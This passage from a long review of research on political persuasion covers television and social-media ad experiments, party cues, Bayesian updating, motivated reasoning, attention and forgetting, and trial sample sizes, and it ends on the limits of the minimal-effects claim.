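The strictest method Sides and colleagues use compares neighbouring counties in the same state that belong to different media markets. For example, Indiana County and Cambria County in Pennsylvania are both largely rural, and Mitt Romney won about 58% of the vote in each in 2012. But one gets its television from Pittsburgh and the other from Johnstown and Altoona, so their residents can see different amounts of advertising for reasons that have little to do with them. The estimated effect of 100 airings with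 this method is 0.018 points, about a ninth of the naive figure. The researchers also checked whether future advertising predicted past results, which would have meant that something else was driving the pattern, and found that it did not.

The table shows the effect of a 100-airing lead in each kind of contest. The ranges cover the results of the two methods.

| Office | Gain in vote share from a lead of 100 airings (pp) |
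|---|---|
| President | 0.02 to 0.03 |
| Senate | 0.04 to 0.06 |
| Governor | 0.06 to 0.09 |
| House of Representatives | 0.08 to 0.09 |
| State attorney general | 0.19 to 0.26 |
| State treasurer | 0.34 to 0.35 |

Jörg Spenkuch and David Toniatti had earlier used the same border method for the presidential elections of 2004 to 2012, with a finer measure of how many advertisements people in each county saw. According to Sides and colleagues, Spenkuch and Toniatti found that a typical difference in advertising (one standard deviation) changed a candidate's vote share by about 0.25 percentage points, close to the equivalent figure of 0.22 in the newer study.

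Researchers disagree about how advertisements affect election results. Spenkuch and Toniatti found that presidential advertising changes which party's supporters turn out, which would be mobilisation. Sides and colleagues argue for persuasion. They found that advertisements for one office did little for candidates for another, and that advertisements worked best where surveys showed that voters knew least. If advertisements mainly brought out partisans, they should help every candidate on the party's ticket, and a given advertising lead should be worth about as much in a race for treasurer as in a race for president. Turnout records from six election cycles also showed no consistent link between advertising and the balance of Democrats and Republicans who voted. This evidence strongly supports persuasion in down-ballot contests, but the effects in presidential contests are so small that both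 explanations remain possible.

Television advertising looks far weaker in these results than in surveys. Sides and colleagues estimate that each airing in the 2012 presidential race amounted to three or four gross rating points, where 100 points means an average of one viewing per person in the market. A lead of 100 airings therefore gives the average person three or four extra chances to see a candidate's advertisements, which together add about 0.02 percentage points. In the surveys that Hewitt and colleagues analysed, a single viewing of a presidential advertisement added 0.8 percentage points. The survey effect is roughly a hundred times larger per viewing, though the comparison is crude because the elections and measures differ. Inattention, fading effects and competing messages probably all contribute to the gap, but nobody has worked out how much each contributes.

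### How a few tenths of a point can decide a race

Suppose that 3 million people in a state vote for one of the two main presidential candidates, and that one candidate airs 1,000 more ads than the other in every market over the last two months of the campaign. Leads of this size are common in the data Sides and colleagues collected. At 0.02 points per 100 airings, this lead adds 0.2 points to the candidate's vote share, or 6,000 votes. If those voters would otherwise have backed the opponent, the gap between the candidates changes by 12,000 votes.

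Presidential elections have been decided by margins like that. Sides and colleagues estimate that a vote in a presidential race costs about $365. At that price, a $10 million advantage in one state might bring in 27,000 votes, enough to have changed the 2016 result in Nevada, Maine, Michigan, Wisconsin or New Hampshire. Votes cost less in other races, at about $200 each for the Senate and $125 for governor.

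Few campaigns can gain a large advertising advantage, however, because the two sides usually match each other's advertising. Even a swing from an extreme disadvantage to an extreme advantage, larger than almost any real campaign experiences, would move a presidential vote by only about half a point. That can decide a very close election, but it is not enough to make up a 5-point deficit.

Timing also matters. Sides and colleagues found that advertisements aired in the summer had no effect on the result, which fits the rapid fading in Texas. But advertisements aired in September mattered about as much as those aired in October, which does not fit, because an effect that fades within a week would be gone by November. Perhaps months of repetition have a more lasting effect than three weeks of one advertisement did in Texas. Or campaigns that advertise more than their opponents in September may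 tend to do so in October too, which would make the effects of the two months hard to separate.

In the 2022 Ohio Senate race, the Democrat Tim Ryan aired 5,503 advertisements in the four weeks before early September, while his opponent, J.D. Vance, ran few. Sides told The New Republic at the time that Ryan's head start was worth something, "but it's not worth very much", and Vance won in November.

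### Online advertisements

Online advertising lets researchers randomise more finely than television does, but the early trials were small. *Does digital advertising affect vote choice* (Coppock, Green and Porter, 2022) reports one of the few trials that measured real votes. In the last two weeks before the 2018 elections, a Democratic-leaning group ran two advertisements about gun control on Facebook and Instagram in randomly chosen ZIP codes across four Florida congressional districts. The researchers compared official results from 853 precincts, adjusted for past elections, and estimated an effect of −0.04 percentage points on the Democratic vote share, with a standard error of 0.85.

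We can learn little from this result alone. The whole campaign cost $60,000, which at $200 a vote would buy about 300 votes, far too few for the trial to detect. People watched at least three seconds of the advertisements more than 1.1 million times but finished them only about 118,000 times. When Coppock, Green and Porter combined their estimate with three earlier trials, none of them statistically significant, the average was 0.7 points, with a standard deviation of 0.4. That suggests a small positive effect, though there may be none.

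One complaint about all such experiments is that they expose people to too little advertising. A pollster compared them to feeding one group a single potato chip, giving the other group none and then checking everyone's health. Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues (2023), in *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment*, addressed this complaint by randomising an entire campaign. In 2020, the left-leaning organisation Acronym spent $8.9 million over eight months on advertisements against Donald Trump and for Joe Biden in five battleground states. It targeted voters it considered persuadable and kept a random group of them off its lists throughout. The targeted voters it found on the platforms received an average of 754 advertisements each.

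The campaign changed average turnout by −0.06 points, with a standard error of 0.12. But Aggarwal and colleagues found that it raised turnout by 0.4 points among people who leaned towards Biden and lowered it by 0.3 points among those who leaned towards Trump, a difference that was only just statistically significant. *A Comment on 'A 2 Million-Person, Campaign-Wide Field Experiment'* (Geissler, Maarouf and colleagues, 2025) confirmed the results with the original data and code, and found larger turnout effects with a different statistical method.

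The trial could not measure how people voted. A Trump supporter who stayed at home may have thought less of him or just lost enthusiasm, and the advertisements may have changed the votes of people who would have turned out anyway. The analysis also leaves out everyone over 55, because Acronym did not keep a full list of the voters it targeted. Even so, the trial is good evidence against the more dramatic claims about online influence. Aggarwal and colleagues consider it implausible that Russia's $150,000 of Facebook advertisements in 2016 changed turnout enough to swing that election.

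Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2026), in *The effects of political advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, took the opposite approach by replacing all political advertisements with other advertisements in the feeds of randomly chosen users. They worked with Meta, which owns both platforms, and kept the change in place for the last six weeks before the 2020 election. The 36,906 participants on Facebook and 25,925 on Instagram knew that their feeds might change, but not that the change concerned advertising. In the comparison group, the average Facebook user saw 132 political advertisements. Removing political advertisements had no detectable effect on turnout, opinions of the candidates, political knowledge or polarisation.

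Much of this advertising was not meant to change minds. Of the presidential advertisements that Facebook users saw, 46% asked for donations and only 26% tried to persuade. Democrats and Republicans mostly saw their own side's advertisements, and undecided voters saw fewer political advertisements than people who had already decided.

The result for votes is also less precise than the headline suggests. Allcott and colleagues removed both parties' advertisements at once, so the effects on the overall vote could cancel out. They therefore estimated how much the advertisements helped the party whose supporters saw them. They found a gain of 2 net votes for every 100 users, with an interval from −0.2 to 4.2, where a switch from one candidate to the other counts as two net votes. The data are consistent with no effect, but also with about two in every hundred users switching, which would be a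 bigger effect than any realistic lead in television advertising has on a presidential race.

Allcott and colleagues can rule out an effect larger than about 30 net votes per $1,000 spent, while Spenkuch and Toniatti's estimate for television works out at about six. In a summary for the Cato Institute, Allcott and colleagues conclude that the advertisements had at most a minimal effect on the election, but were so cheap that they may still have been worth buying.

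The study also tested targeting. For another group of Facebook users, Meta removed only the advertisements that campaigns had targeted using their own data, such as lists of supporters or website visitors. These made up 62% of all political advertisements on Facebook. Removing them seemed to raise Trump's vote slightly, but the result was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of outcomes tested. Allcott and colleagues think it was probably chance, because removing all political advertisements had no such effect. Campaigns seem to have used their data mostly to find people who already supported them.

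## Why do party loyalty and prior beliefs blunt political messages?

Most voters in an American general election can choose a candidate without hearing from any campaign, because the ballot tells them which party each candidate belongs to. Kalla and Broockman base their explanation for the near-zero effect of late campaign contact on this fact. But voters may also hold opinions too firm for one message to shift, pay too little attention to take it in, or forget it before they vote. These explanations often predict the same small effect, so the useful evidence comes from cases where their predictions differ.

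### The party label

A *party cue* is a party label that voters use to identify which candidate or policy belongs to their side. Kalla and Broockman argue that a campaign message can change a vote by giving people new information or by reminding them of something they already know. Both are hard by October of an election year. The news has repeated the main facts for weeks, so voters who still don't know a candidate's position on trade probably aren't interested in learning it. Once voters have heard both sides and seen the party label, reminding them of one more consideration has little effect.

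Campaigns also have fewer voters to win over with new facts. A Republican who supports abortion rights has a reason to vote against her party, and a campaign can point that out, much as the abortion-rights group did in Oregon. Political scientists call such voters cross-pressured, and their numbers have fallen as Americans' views on race and policy have come to match their party more closely. Most voters who learn more about the candidates' positions now find more reasons to vote as they would have anyway.

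Campaigns' better results on ballot measures fit this theory but cannot isolate the effect of the party label. Survey experiments do this by changing only the label. Roush and Sood (2026), in *An Unclear Gap*, showed people small falls in unemployment and inflation and asked whether things had got better, stayed about the same or got worse. Some versions of the question mentioned President Obama, a Democrat, and others the Republican Congress. On a scale from 0 for "worse" to 100 for "better", people rated the same figures 5 to 10 points lower when the question mentioned the party they opposed. Party cues can also change which policies people support. *Does issue importance attenuate partisan cue-taking?* cites Seth Hill and Gregory Huber's finding that people shifted their own positions towards their party's after learning how its members of Congress had voted.

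The party label clearly matters, but it does not seem to stop people listening. Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023), in *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues*, tested 48 messages on 24 policy issues. Some participants also learned that their own party's leader, Donald Trump or Joe Biden, opposed the message's position. The leader's position often moved people more than the message did, but the message had no less effect on people who knew their leader disagreed with it. They appeared to treat the two as separate pieces of information and add them up. Brailey and Kelly (2024), in *A Robustness Reproduction of Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023)*, reran the analysis and found the results held up.

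This is a problem for the simplest version of the party-cue theory. Suppose an argument moves people 4 points towards a policy and their leader's opposition moves them 6 points away. Someone who hears both ends up 2 points further from the policy, but still 4 points closer to it than if they had heard only the leader, and a randomised trial of the argument would detect that difference. If the same is true of candidates, party loyalty alone should not reduce the effect of an extra message to zero.

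A voter who prefers her party's candidate by 60 points on a 100-point scale can move 4 points towards the opponent and still vote the same way. When party loyalty is strong, few voters are close to switching, so a message can slightly shift opinions of the candidates across the whole electorate while changing almost no votes.

### Firm opinions

A sensible person who already has good reasons for an opinion should not abandon it because of one leaflet. Bayesian statistics offers a rule for how far such a person should move, which the political scientist Alexander Coppock discusses at length: see Coppock (2022), in *Persuasion in Parallel*. In its commonest form, the new belief is an average of the old belief and the message, each weighted by its precision:

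new belief = (prior belief × prior precision + message × message precision) / (prior precision + message precision)

Precision is 1 divided by the square of the standard deviation, which here measures uncertainty. A firm opinion or a reliable message has a small standard deviation, and so high precision.

Suppose a voter rates a policy at 20 on a scale from 0 to 100, and hears a message arguing that it deserves 80. She weights her opinion and the message by their precision, which is 1 divided by the square of the standard deviation. She gives the message a standard deviation of 20, so its precision is 1/400, or 0.0025. If her own opinion is firm, with a standard deviation of 5, its precision is 1/25, or 0.04. Her new rating is then (20 × 0.04 + 80 × 0.0025) / 0.0425, or about 23.5, so the message moves her about 3.5 points. If her opinion is as uncertain as the message, the two count equally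 and she moves 30 points, to 50.

The rule also shows why one more message can have so little effect. A second message of the same kind would move the uncertain voter from 50 to 60, and a third from 60 to 65. The forty-first would add about 0.03 points. Even that overstates the effect, because the calculation treats every message as independent evidence, and most campaign advertisements repeat each other.

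Distrust of a source has a similar effect. Coppock imagines a climate sceptic who thinks there is a 1% chance that climate change is real. She reads a scientific report that the earth is warming, but believes scientists would publish such a report almost regardless of the truth, with 99% probability if climate change is real and 98% if it is not. Coppock calculates that if she follows the rules of probability, the report raises her belief only from 1% to 1.01%.

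The best evidence for this mechanism is Broockman and Kalla's finding that messages about less familiar candidates persuade more. Two experiments in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (Guess and Coppock, 2018) also support it. In June 2016, about ten days after a mass shooting in Orlando, a national sample of 2,122 people saw graphs suggesting that gun control either reduced deaths or did not. The graphs had almost no effect on an index of their policy preferences. In the other experiment, nearly 1,200 people recruited online watched two videos about the minimum wage, and many changed their answers substantially. Among supporters of a higher minimum wage, watching two videos in favour raised the wage they wanted by about $1.40 an hour compared with watching one from each side, and watching two against lowered it by about $1.70.

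Guess and Coppock suggest that the national argument about guns that month may have made opinions hard to move. That is plausible, though the studies also used different formats (graphs and videos) and different samples.

The Bayesian account is hard to test as a general theory of how people think. In laboratory experiments, people watched someone draw coloured balls from one of two urns and judged how likely each urn was to be the source. They consistently changed their estimates less than Bayes' rule required. But Coppock points out that the theory lets people hold any view about what a piece of evidence implies, so almost any response, including moving the wrong way, fits some version of it. The weighted average is useful because it predicts something narrower, that people should move towards the message, and move less when their opinions are firm or they distrust the source.

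### Attention

Zaller's *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992) presents the receive-accept-sample model, the best-known account of who changes their mind. The model distinguishes receiving a message from accepting it, and both steps depend on how closely a person follows politics. When an interviewer later asks for an opinion, people *sample* the relevant considerations that come to mind and answer based on those.

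People who follow politics closely receive most messages, but they also know which ones conflict with their values and have plenty of counterarguments. People who ignore politics lack these defences, so they are open to persuasion, but few messages reach them. The chance that someone changes their mind is the chance of receiving the message multiplied by the chance of accepting it once received. With invented numbers:

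| Attention to politics | Receive the message | Accept it if received | Change their minds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 60% | 6% |
| Middling | 50% | 30% | 15% |
| High | 90% | 5% | 4.5% |

People who pay a moderate amount of attention change most in this example, but a message prominent enough to reach almost everyone would have its largest effect on the least attentive.

Zaller's model can explain the inattentive converts in Erie County. An experiment by Coppock, Emily Ekins and David Kirby also gives it some support. They asked people to read a newspaper article by Rand Paul, a Republican senator, arguing for a flat income tax, and measured support for the tax on a seven-point scale. Among people recruited online, the article raised support by 1.13 points for Republicans and 0.54 for Democrats. Coppock reports gains about half as large, 0.52 and 0.29, among policy professionals such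 as congressional staff and journalists. The professionals presumably knew the arguments already, but the two samples also differed in other ways, so this is suggestive at best.

The canvassing trials are harder to reconcile with this model. Canvassers reach people who would never seek out political news, so under the model some of them should be easy to persuade. Kalla and Broockman found no such effect near a general election. One possible reason is that their trials included only people who had agreed to take a political survey. These people probably follow politics more than average, so the trials may have missed many of those with the fewest defences against persuasion.

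### Forgetting and catching up

Advertising that persuades voters in the summer may no longer affect them by the November election. In *How Quickly We Forget* (2013), Seth Hill, James Lo, Lynn Vavreck and Zaller measured how long television advertising affected voters in the 2000 presidential election and the state and congressional elections of 2006. Most of the effect faded quickly. Advertisements moved voters more in the 2006 races, but the effect disappeared faster and more completely. Some of the presidential effect lasted at least six weeks. The researchers proposed that people use two kinds of memory. Some of an advertisement's effect lasts only while people remember its content, and some goes into a running judgement of the candidate that remains after they forget the details.

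In a 1993 paper, the political scientists Andrew Gelman and Gary King offered a different reason why early gains vanish. They asked why polls swing widely during a presidential campaign even though researchers can predict the result fairly well months ahead from the state of the economy and voters' party and background. They argued that voters have not yet worked out their preferences when pollsters first call, but learn enough during the campaign to match their vote to their lasting interests and loyalties. On this view, a voter whom a canvasser wins over in August may still remember the conversation well in November, but by then she has other information on which to base her vote.

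Early effects can disappear in this way without anyone forgetting anything. Suppose the uncertain voter who moved from 20 to 50 after one message has a neighbour, also at 20, who heard nothing. If both then hear ten messages like the first, the voter reaches 75 and the neighbour 74.5. The gap between them shrinks from 30 points to half a point because the neighbour has caught up.

Both processes seem to be real. Rick Perry's television advertisements in Texas lost their effect within a week in January 2006, long before enough other information about the general election could have arrived to replace them, so forgetting explains that case better. But forgetting cannot explain why repeating the same mailers or doorstep conversations in October fails to win voters back, because a reminder should work as well as the original message if people had only forgotten it. Gelman and King's account fits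 that failure better, since by October voters have learned most of what the message could tell them.

Changes in opinion about policy last somewhat longer than changes in opinion about candidates. Across his experiments, Coppock finds that between a third and a half of the initial effect remains after ten days. He measured attitudes again after 30 days in only one study, and found no further decline after the tenth day. Most people rarely think about these policy questions, and there is little news in the meantime to counteract the message.

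### Do people argue unwelcome evidence away?

The theory of *motivated reasoning* makes voters look less reasonable than the explanations so far. It holds that people want to be right but also want to reach particular conclusions, and that the second desire often distorts how they handle evidence. In its strongest form, the theory predicts *backlash*, where evidence against someone's opinion makes them hold it more strongly. If backlash were common, campaigns might have no average effect because they drove away as many voters as they won.

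*Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs* (Taber and Lodge, 2006) did more than any other study to bring the theory into political science. Taber and Lodge recruited 126 students at Stony Brook University in New York for one experiment and 136 for another. They told the students to put their feelings aside, then had them read arguments about gun control and affirmative action taken from parties and interest groups.

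In Taber and Lodge's experiments, students rated arguments for their own side as stronger, and when asked to write down their thoughts, they mostly attacked the arguments they disagreed with. The best-informed students and those with the strongest opinions spent 25% to 50% longer reading unwelcome arguments than welcome ones. When students could choose what to read, well-informed opponents of gun control picked an average of six arguments from their own side and only two from the other. Many students also became more extreme. After reading four arguments for affirmative action and four against, the best-informed third held opinions about 27% further from the middle than before.

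Coppock accepts that people rate, criticise and choose arguments in this lopsided way, but denies that it proves they are protecting their opinions. He gives the example of a climate sceptic who thinks that only 5% of studies are any good, that a good study has a 1% chance of finding that climate change is real, and that a bad one has a 95% chance. If a study finds that climate change is real, she should conclude that there is a 0.05% chance it is any good. If it finds that climate change is a hoax, the chance is 51%. Given her beliefs, it makes sense for her to criticise the first study and trust the second. Those beliefs are wrong, but she can reach these conclusions without wanting a particular answer.

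He also disputes the finding that students became more extreme. The students who chose their own reading mostly chose arguments they agreed with, so they may have moved in the direction of what they read. This is a good objection to that part of the study, but it does not apply to the 27% figure, which came from a balanced set of eight arguments that every student read. His other objection, which does apply to that figure, is that no comparison group answered the questions twice without reading any arguments. Taber and Lodge therefore cannot separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of answering again. The figure also rests on only 44 students.

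Guess and Coppock ran the kind of trial this criticism calls for. They recruited nearly 700 people with clear views for or against the death penalty and randomly assigned them two research reports. Each report found that executions reduced crime, increased it or made no clear difference. The reports were adapted from a famous 1979 study by Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper, who had concluded that mixed evidence drives people further apart. Lord and his colleagues had asked participants whether they felt their views had changed, whereas Guess and Coppock compared people who had read different reports.

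Supporters and opponents of the death penalty both moved towards the evidence they read. In both groups, reading two reports that executions reduce crime, rather than two that they increase it, raised belief in deterrence by about one point on a seven-point scale. Across all three of Guess and Coppock's experiments, 23 of 24 estimated effects were in the direction of the information. In the gun-control experiment, even supporters of gun control, who had most reason to resist evidence against it, showed a clear shift on one question. After reading that evidence, they were 7 or 8 percentage points less likely to favour stricter laws.

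Coppock calls this pattern *persuasion in parallel*. People on opposite sides start far apart and stay far apart, but the same information moves them in the same direction by similar amounts. Other research also suggests that backlash is rare. Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported in 2010 that correcting false claims about weapons in Iraq could strengthen belief in those claims. Guess and Coppock note that when Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter tried 36 versions of that experiment on different issues, only one backfired.

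The claim that people move by *similar amounts* is weaker. Online, the flat-tax article moved Republicans twice as far as Democrats. In the death-penalty experiment, the same change of evidence moved support for the policy by about 0.7 points among supporters and only 0.2 among opponents. Opponents accepted the evidence on deterrence as readily as anyone, but it barely changed their view of executions, presumably because they object to executions for other reasons. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* also reports that messages written by an AI model had more effect on people who already supported the policy, which is closer to what Klapper called reinforcement.

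Coppock excludes party cues from his claim. *Endorsements vs. information* (Baxter-King, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) compared politicians' endorsements of vaccines with factual information about them in ten experiments on 85,191 Americans during the COVID-19 pandemic. In October 2020, an endorsement by Trump made Republicans more willing to be vaccinated and Democrats less willing. By April 2021, endorsements by Obama and Biden reduced willingness among unvaccinated people in both parties, which surprised the researchers. Factual information had similar effects on both parties when it had any effect, so backlash does happen, but mostly in response to who is speaking.

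The evidence favours Coppock on the main point. People who read an unwelcome argument usually move slightly towards it, even while disliking and criticising it, so backlash cannot explain why campaigns have so little effect. Taber and Lodge's finding about what people choose to read may matter more outside the laboratory, where voters can skip articles by the other side.

### Are people hard to fool?

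The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier goes further and argues that resistance to persuasion is mostly a sign of good judgement. His argument in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) is evolutionary. If listeners had routinely believed whatever suited the speaker, they would have done better to stop listening, and human communication would have collapsed. People must therefore have ways of filtering what they hear, which he calls open vigilance. They check whether a claim fits what they already believe, and whether the speaker is competent and means them well. They tend to reject an implausible claim unless it comes with a good argument or from a source they trust.

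Mercier uses this to explain why mass persuasion so often fails. A campaign advertisement comes from a stranger with an obvious motive, offers little argument and contradicts what half its audience believes. He adds that many false beliefs that do spread have little effect on behaviour. Many Americans said they believed the 2016 rumour that a Washington pizzeria was hiding a child-abuse ring, but almost none acted as though children were in danger, although one man did turn up with a rifle.

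His account fits much of the evidence. It explains why a party leader's position can outweigh an argument, and why an endorsement from a distrusted politician can backfire. It also explains Coppock's results without assuming that people defend their opinions for comfort.

The strongest objection is that people can judge a message only by how it appears to them, so they will accept a false claim that seems plausible and appears to come from a competent source. In Guess and Coppock's experiments, for example, participants shifted a full point on whether the death penalty deters crime after reading about studies that the researchers had made up. Repetition can also make false claims seem more plausible. In a 2015 experiment, Lisa Fazio and colleagues found that people rated false statements, such as "a sari is the short pleated skirt worn by Scots", as more likely to be true if they had seen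 them before, even when they knew the right answer.

Mercier can reply that trusting researchers is reasonable and that participants had nothing at stake. That is fair, but it makes his theory hard to refute, because he can explain any successful deception by saying that the message passed the checks. It also means that vigilance protects people best against persuaders who are clumsy, openly partisan or unable to answer questions. Most of the campaigns in these trials fit that description, but an AI system need not.

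## Do tiny effects per contact mean that whole campaigns do not matter?

Tiny effects per contact do not by themselves mean that whole campaigns do not matter. The trials measure what one more contact adds to a campaign, not how people would have voted if there had been no campaign.

The total effect of a campaign can be much larger than the marginal effect of its last contact. Suppose a campaign contacts each voter ten times. The first contact moves the vote by 2 percentage points, and each later one moves it half as much as the one before. The campaign gains 4 points in total, yet a trial of an eleventh contact would find an effect of about 0.002 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Small effects can also add up undetected. If each of the ten contacts moved the vote by 0.2 points, a typical trial would not detect any of them, but the campaign would still gain 2 points. Kalla and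 Broockman concede that this may be happening, and suggest that a party could find out by randomly choosing which districts to target, or which strategy to use in each.

### If a campaign fell silent

A randomized trial can measure the effect of the contact being tested even if rival campaigns cancel each other out. But it cannot show what would happen if one side stopped campaigning and left the other's arguments unanswered, because people in the control group have also heard from both campaigns.

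Gordon and Hartmann (2013), in *Advertising Effects in Presidential Elections*, modeled how county votes in 2000 and 2004 responded to television advertising, then estimated the results if neither side had advertised on television. Campaigns advertise most where the race is close, which can make simple comparisons misleading, so the study relied on differences in advertising caused by airtime prices. Without television advertising, the model estimated that George W. Bush would have gained Oregon in 2000 but lost Florida and New Hampshire, and with them the presidency. In 2004, he would have won by a wider margin, adding Wisconsin. Turnout would have fallen by about 3 million people in each election.

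Gordon and Hartmann do not offer this as a prediction, because without television ads candidates might have canvassed more or even changed their policies. Their estimates are also on the high side. They find that 1,000 gross rating points, or ten viewings for the average person, bring a candidate 1.5% to 1.7% more votes, several times what later research on county results implies. But Bush's official margin in Florida was 537 votes, so a much smaller effect could have changed the outcome. Even when rival campaigns almost cancel each other out, the remaining difference can decide an election.

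There is less evidence on what would happen if only one side stopped campaigning. In research on county results, the estimated effect of even the most lopsided television advertising is about half a point in a presidential race. That is far smaller than the landslide Zaller expected, but it covers only television. No recent major-party nominee has given up advertising, canvassing, rallies and interviews all at once, so nobody has measured how many votes that would lose.

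### Have voters already heard too much?

A hundredth leaflet may do nothing even if the first few worked. Kalla and Broockman reply that contact still changes votes in hard-fought primaries and ballot-measure contests, and that few people in their canvassing trials had received any other canvassing visit.

These replies do not address another kind of saturation, with information instead of visits. Nearly all the voters had lived through months of news and advertising about the same candidates, and Kalla and Broockman's theory is that by October voters have absorbed all the information they care to keep. If the theory is right, a late visit could have no effect even if everything voters heard before it had a large total effect.

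Allcott and colleagues' experiment comes closer to measuring a total effect, because it removed every political advertisement from people's Facebook or Instagram feeds for six weeks. The average Facebook user in the comparison group saw 23 political advertisements a week, and the most heavily targeted 1% saw at least 175. Allcott and colleagues cite an estimate that the average American saw 8.4 a week on television before the presidential elections of 2004 to 2012. Removing the advertisements from people's feeds changed opinions of Donald Trump by at most 0.024 standard deviations, a tiny amount. The researchers found no significant effect on votes or opinions even among people they expected to see unusually many advertisements.

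This is good evidence that saturation does not hide a large effect of advertising on these two platforms. A trial of one extra advertisement could miss such an effect, but this experiment removed all the advertisements. Participants still had television, newspapers and conversations with relatives, so the experiment measured only what the platforms' advertisements together added to those other influences.

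### How many voters would a trial need?

Many trials are too small to detect effects that a campaign would care about. The usual formula for the number of people needed in each group is:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × p(1 − p) / d²

In this formula, p is the share of people who support the candidate and d is the effect the researchers want to detect. The value 1.96 is the usual standard for statistical significance, and 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of meeting that standard if the effect is real. In an evenly divided electorate, p is 0.5. For an effect of half a percentage point, d is 0.005 and n is about 157,000 per group. The trial therefore needs about 314,000 voters, all of whom must report how they voted. If only half of the treated group read the leaflet, the average effect is half as large and the trial needs four times as many people.

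In the Washington state canvassing trial, adjusting for people's earlier opinions cut the required sample nearly eightfold. The same adjustment would bring the sample needed here down to about 20,000. But the August 2016 trial in Ohio reached fewer than 400 people in each group. Its standard error for the immediate effect in the Senate race was 2.4 points, so it could reliably detect only effects of about 7 points or more.

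Pooling the trials solves much, but not all, of this problem. The average effect of personal contact near a general election is 0.58 points, with a standard error of about 0.55. A pooled analysis this precise would usually detect a true effect only if it were around 1.5 points or larger. Kalla and Broockman call the effect of personal contact zero, but the data show only that it is probably less than a point or two.

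### Do averages hide opposite reactions?

An average effect of zero could also mean that a message wins some voters and drives away just as many. The North Carolina leaflet that attracted Black voters and repelled white ones seems to have done something like this.

Kalla and Broockman found that the 29 estimates from late in general elections did not vary more than chance would explain. Differences as large as those observed would arise about a quarter of the time (p = 0.26) even if every programme had the same effect. They did find real variation among the 11 estimates of the immediate effects of early contact (p = 0.01), but it disappeared when they left out one study of several kinds of advertising.

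The test is weaker evidence than it seems. Some of the 29 estimates are so imprecise that they are consistent with almost any effect. The interval for one canvassing study runs from −64 to 112 points. More importantly, the test only detects differences between studies. If every campaign pleased half its audience and annoyed the other half equally, every study would find an average effect of zero, and the test would miss the opposing effects.

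Comparing groups of voters within a study is a better way to check for opposite reactions. In their own canvassing trials, Kalla and Broockman found no consistent effect among independents, and no sign that visits meant to persuade people raised turnout among existing supporters. They warn that these tests probably lack the statistical power to detect modest differences. Allcott and colleagues had far larger samples and also found no significant differences by party, by race or between decided and undecided voters. Large opposite reactions are therefore unlikely to be common, but smaller ones could easily go undetected.

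### What contact trials leave out

Campaigns do much more than contact voters. Candidates choose their positions, respond to scandals, court journalists and try to get the public talking about issues that favor them, which political scientists call agenda setting. Trials of voter contact provide almost no evidence about these activities, and Kalla and Broockman place them outside the scope of their argument.

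They give the example of a Democrat who mails voters a list of her popular positions. If the news has already reported those positions, the mail will probably win few votes, but she might well lose votes by abandoning them. A trial of the mail doesn't measure the value of her platform, because voters who get the mail and voters who don't all face the same candidate with the same platform.

Polls taken before and after a scandal or a speech are less reliable than an experiment for measuring its effect. Kalla and Broockman caution that many apparent effects of campaign events may reflect changes in who answers the pollsters. If a candidate has a bad week and disheartened supporters stop taking surveys, the candidate's support will seem to fall even if nobody has changed their mind.

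### How far do voters move during a campaign?

The 62-election study by Le Pennec and Pons avoids part of this problem, because interviewers questioned a new group of voters each day before an election and then questioned the same people again afterward. If voters settle on a candidate during the campaign, people first interviewed closer to election day should be more likely to vote as they said they would.

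Sixty days before the election, 71% of voters named the candidate they eventually voted for. By the last day, 88% did. That 17-point increase is the study's lower estimate of the share who decided late. The upper estimate, 29%, adds the 12% whose answers still did not match their vote on the last day, though some of them may have misreported their vote. Voters' own memories are a bad guide to when they decided. In the surveys that asked, 48% said they had decided during the campaign.

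Individual changes can cancel out, so Le Pennec and Pons also compared the vote shares implied by each day's interviews with how the same people finally voted. The gap fell from 8 points to 3.2 over the two months, a shift that could change the winner of many elections. This shift probably overstates the movement in the electorate as a whole. The daily samples averaged fewer than 60 voters per election, and in samples that small, changes of mind seldom cancel out exactly even if they do across the country. The researchers gave more weight to larger samples, which reduces this problem but does not remove it.

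The share of voters naming their eventual choice rose about two-thirds less in the United States than in the other countries, even though American campaigns spend far more per person. The increase was somewhat larger in swing states, where campaigns concentrate their efforts, but the difference was only marginally significant.

Voters' policy preferences hardly changed, but their views on which issue was most important did, as did, less clearly, their beliefs about the candidates. On days when more people named the same most important issue as they did after the election, more also named the candidate they eventually voted for. This correlation fits the idea that campaigns work partly through agenda setting, but a third factor could have caused both changes.

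Television debates do not seem to explain the 17-point increase. Le Pennec and Pons examined 56 debates in seven countries, comparing people interviewed in the three days after a debate with people interviewed on the day itself, most of them before it began. They measured whether people named their eventual choice, so they could detect an effect even if a debate pushed voters in opposite directions. They found none, and could rule out an average increase of more than half a point per debate, or 3% of the total. They also found no clear effect of 27 natural and industrial disasters, though that estimate is much less precise.

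Le Pennec and Pons infer that voters mostly respond to information from the media, campaign activists and other citizens. This is plausible, but they inferred it largely by elimination and did not measure how many votes each source changed. In the United States, the canvassing trials give little reason to think that activists change many votes. Le Pennec and Pons also acknowledge that some voters may have had the information for months and only thought about it near the election, in which case 17 points is too high an estimate of the effect of new information.

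Lazarsfeld's older explanation, from his study of Erie County, is that campaigns activate existing loyalties. Le Pennec and Pons reject it because the share of people naming their eventual choice rose about 60% less among those who voted for the party they identified with than among those who voted for another. But most voters who identify with a party vote for it. If four in five do, these loyal voters would still make up about three in five of the late deciders, even at the lower rate. The data are therefore consistent with a lot of activation alongside real changes of mind.

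### How far the minimal-effects claim reaches

The evidence best supports a narrow version of the claim. In the last two months of an American general election with party labels on the ballot, one more ordinary visit, call, leaflet or advertisement changes the vote of very few of the people it reaches. Personal contact probably changes the votes of fewer than two in a hundred people on average, and mail has even less effect.

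No trial has compared a campaign with silence, so tiny effects per contact do not show that a candidate could stop campaigning and lose nothing. Voters can also be persuaded, since the same methods work on ballot measures and, for a while, early in a general election. Many voters decide late, but this alone does not show that campaigns are powerful, because Le Pennec and Pons use "campaign" to mean the whole election season, including news coverage and conversations between friends. Much of what voters hear in those two months comes from people who are not trying to win their votes.

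## When do attempts to persuade the public succeed?

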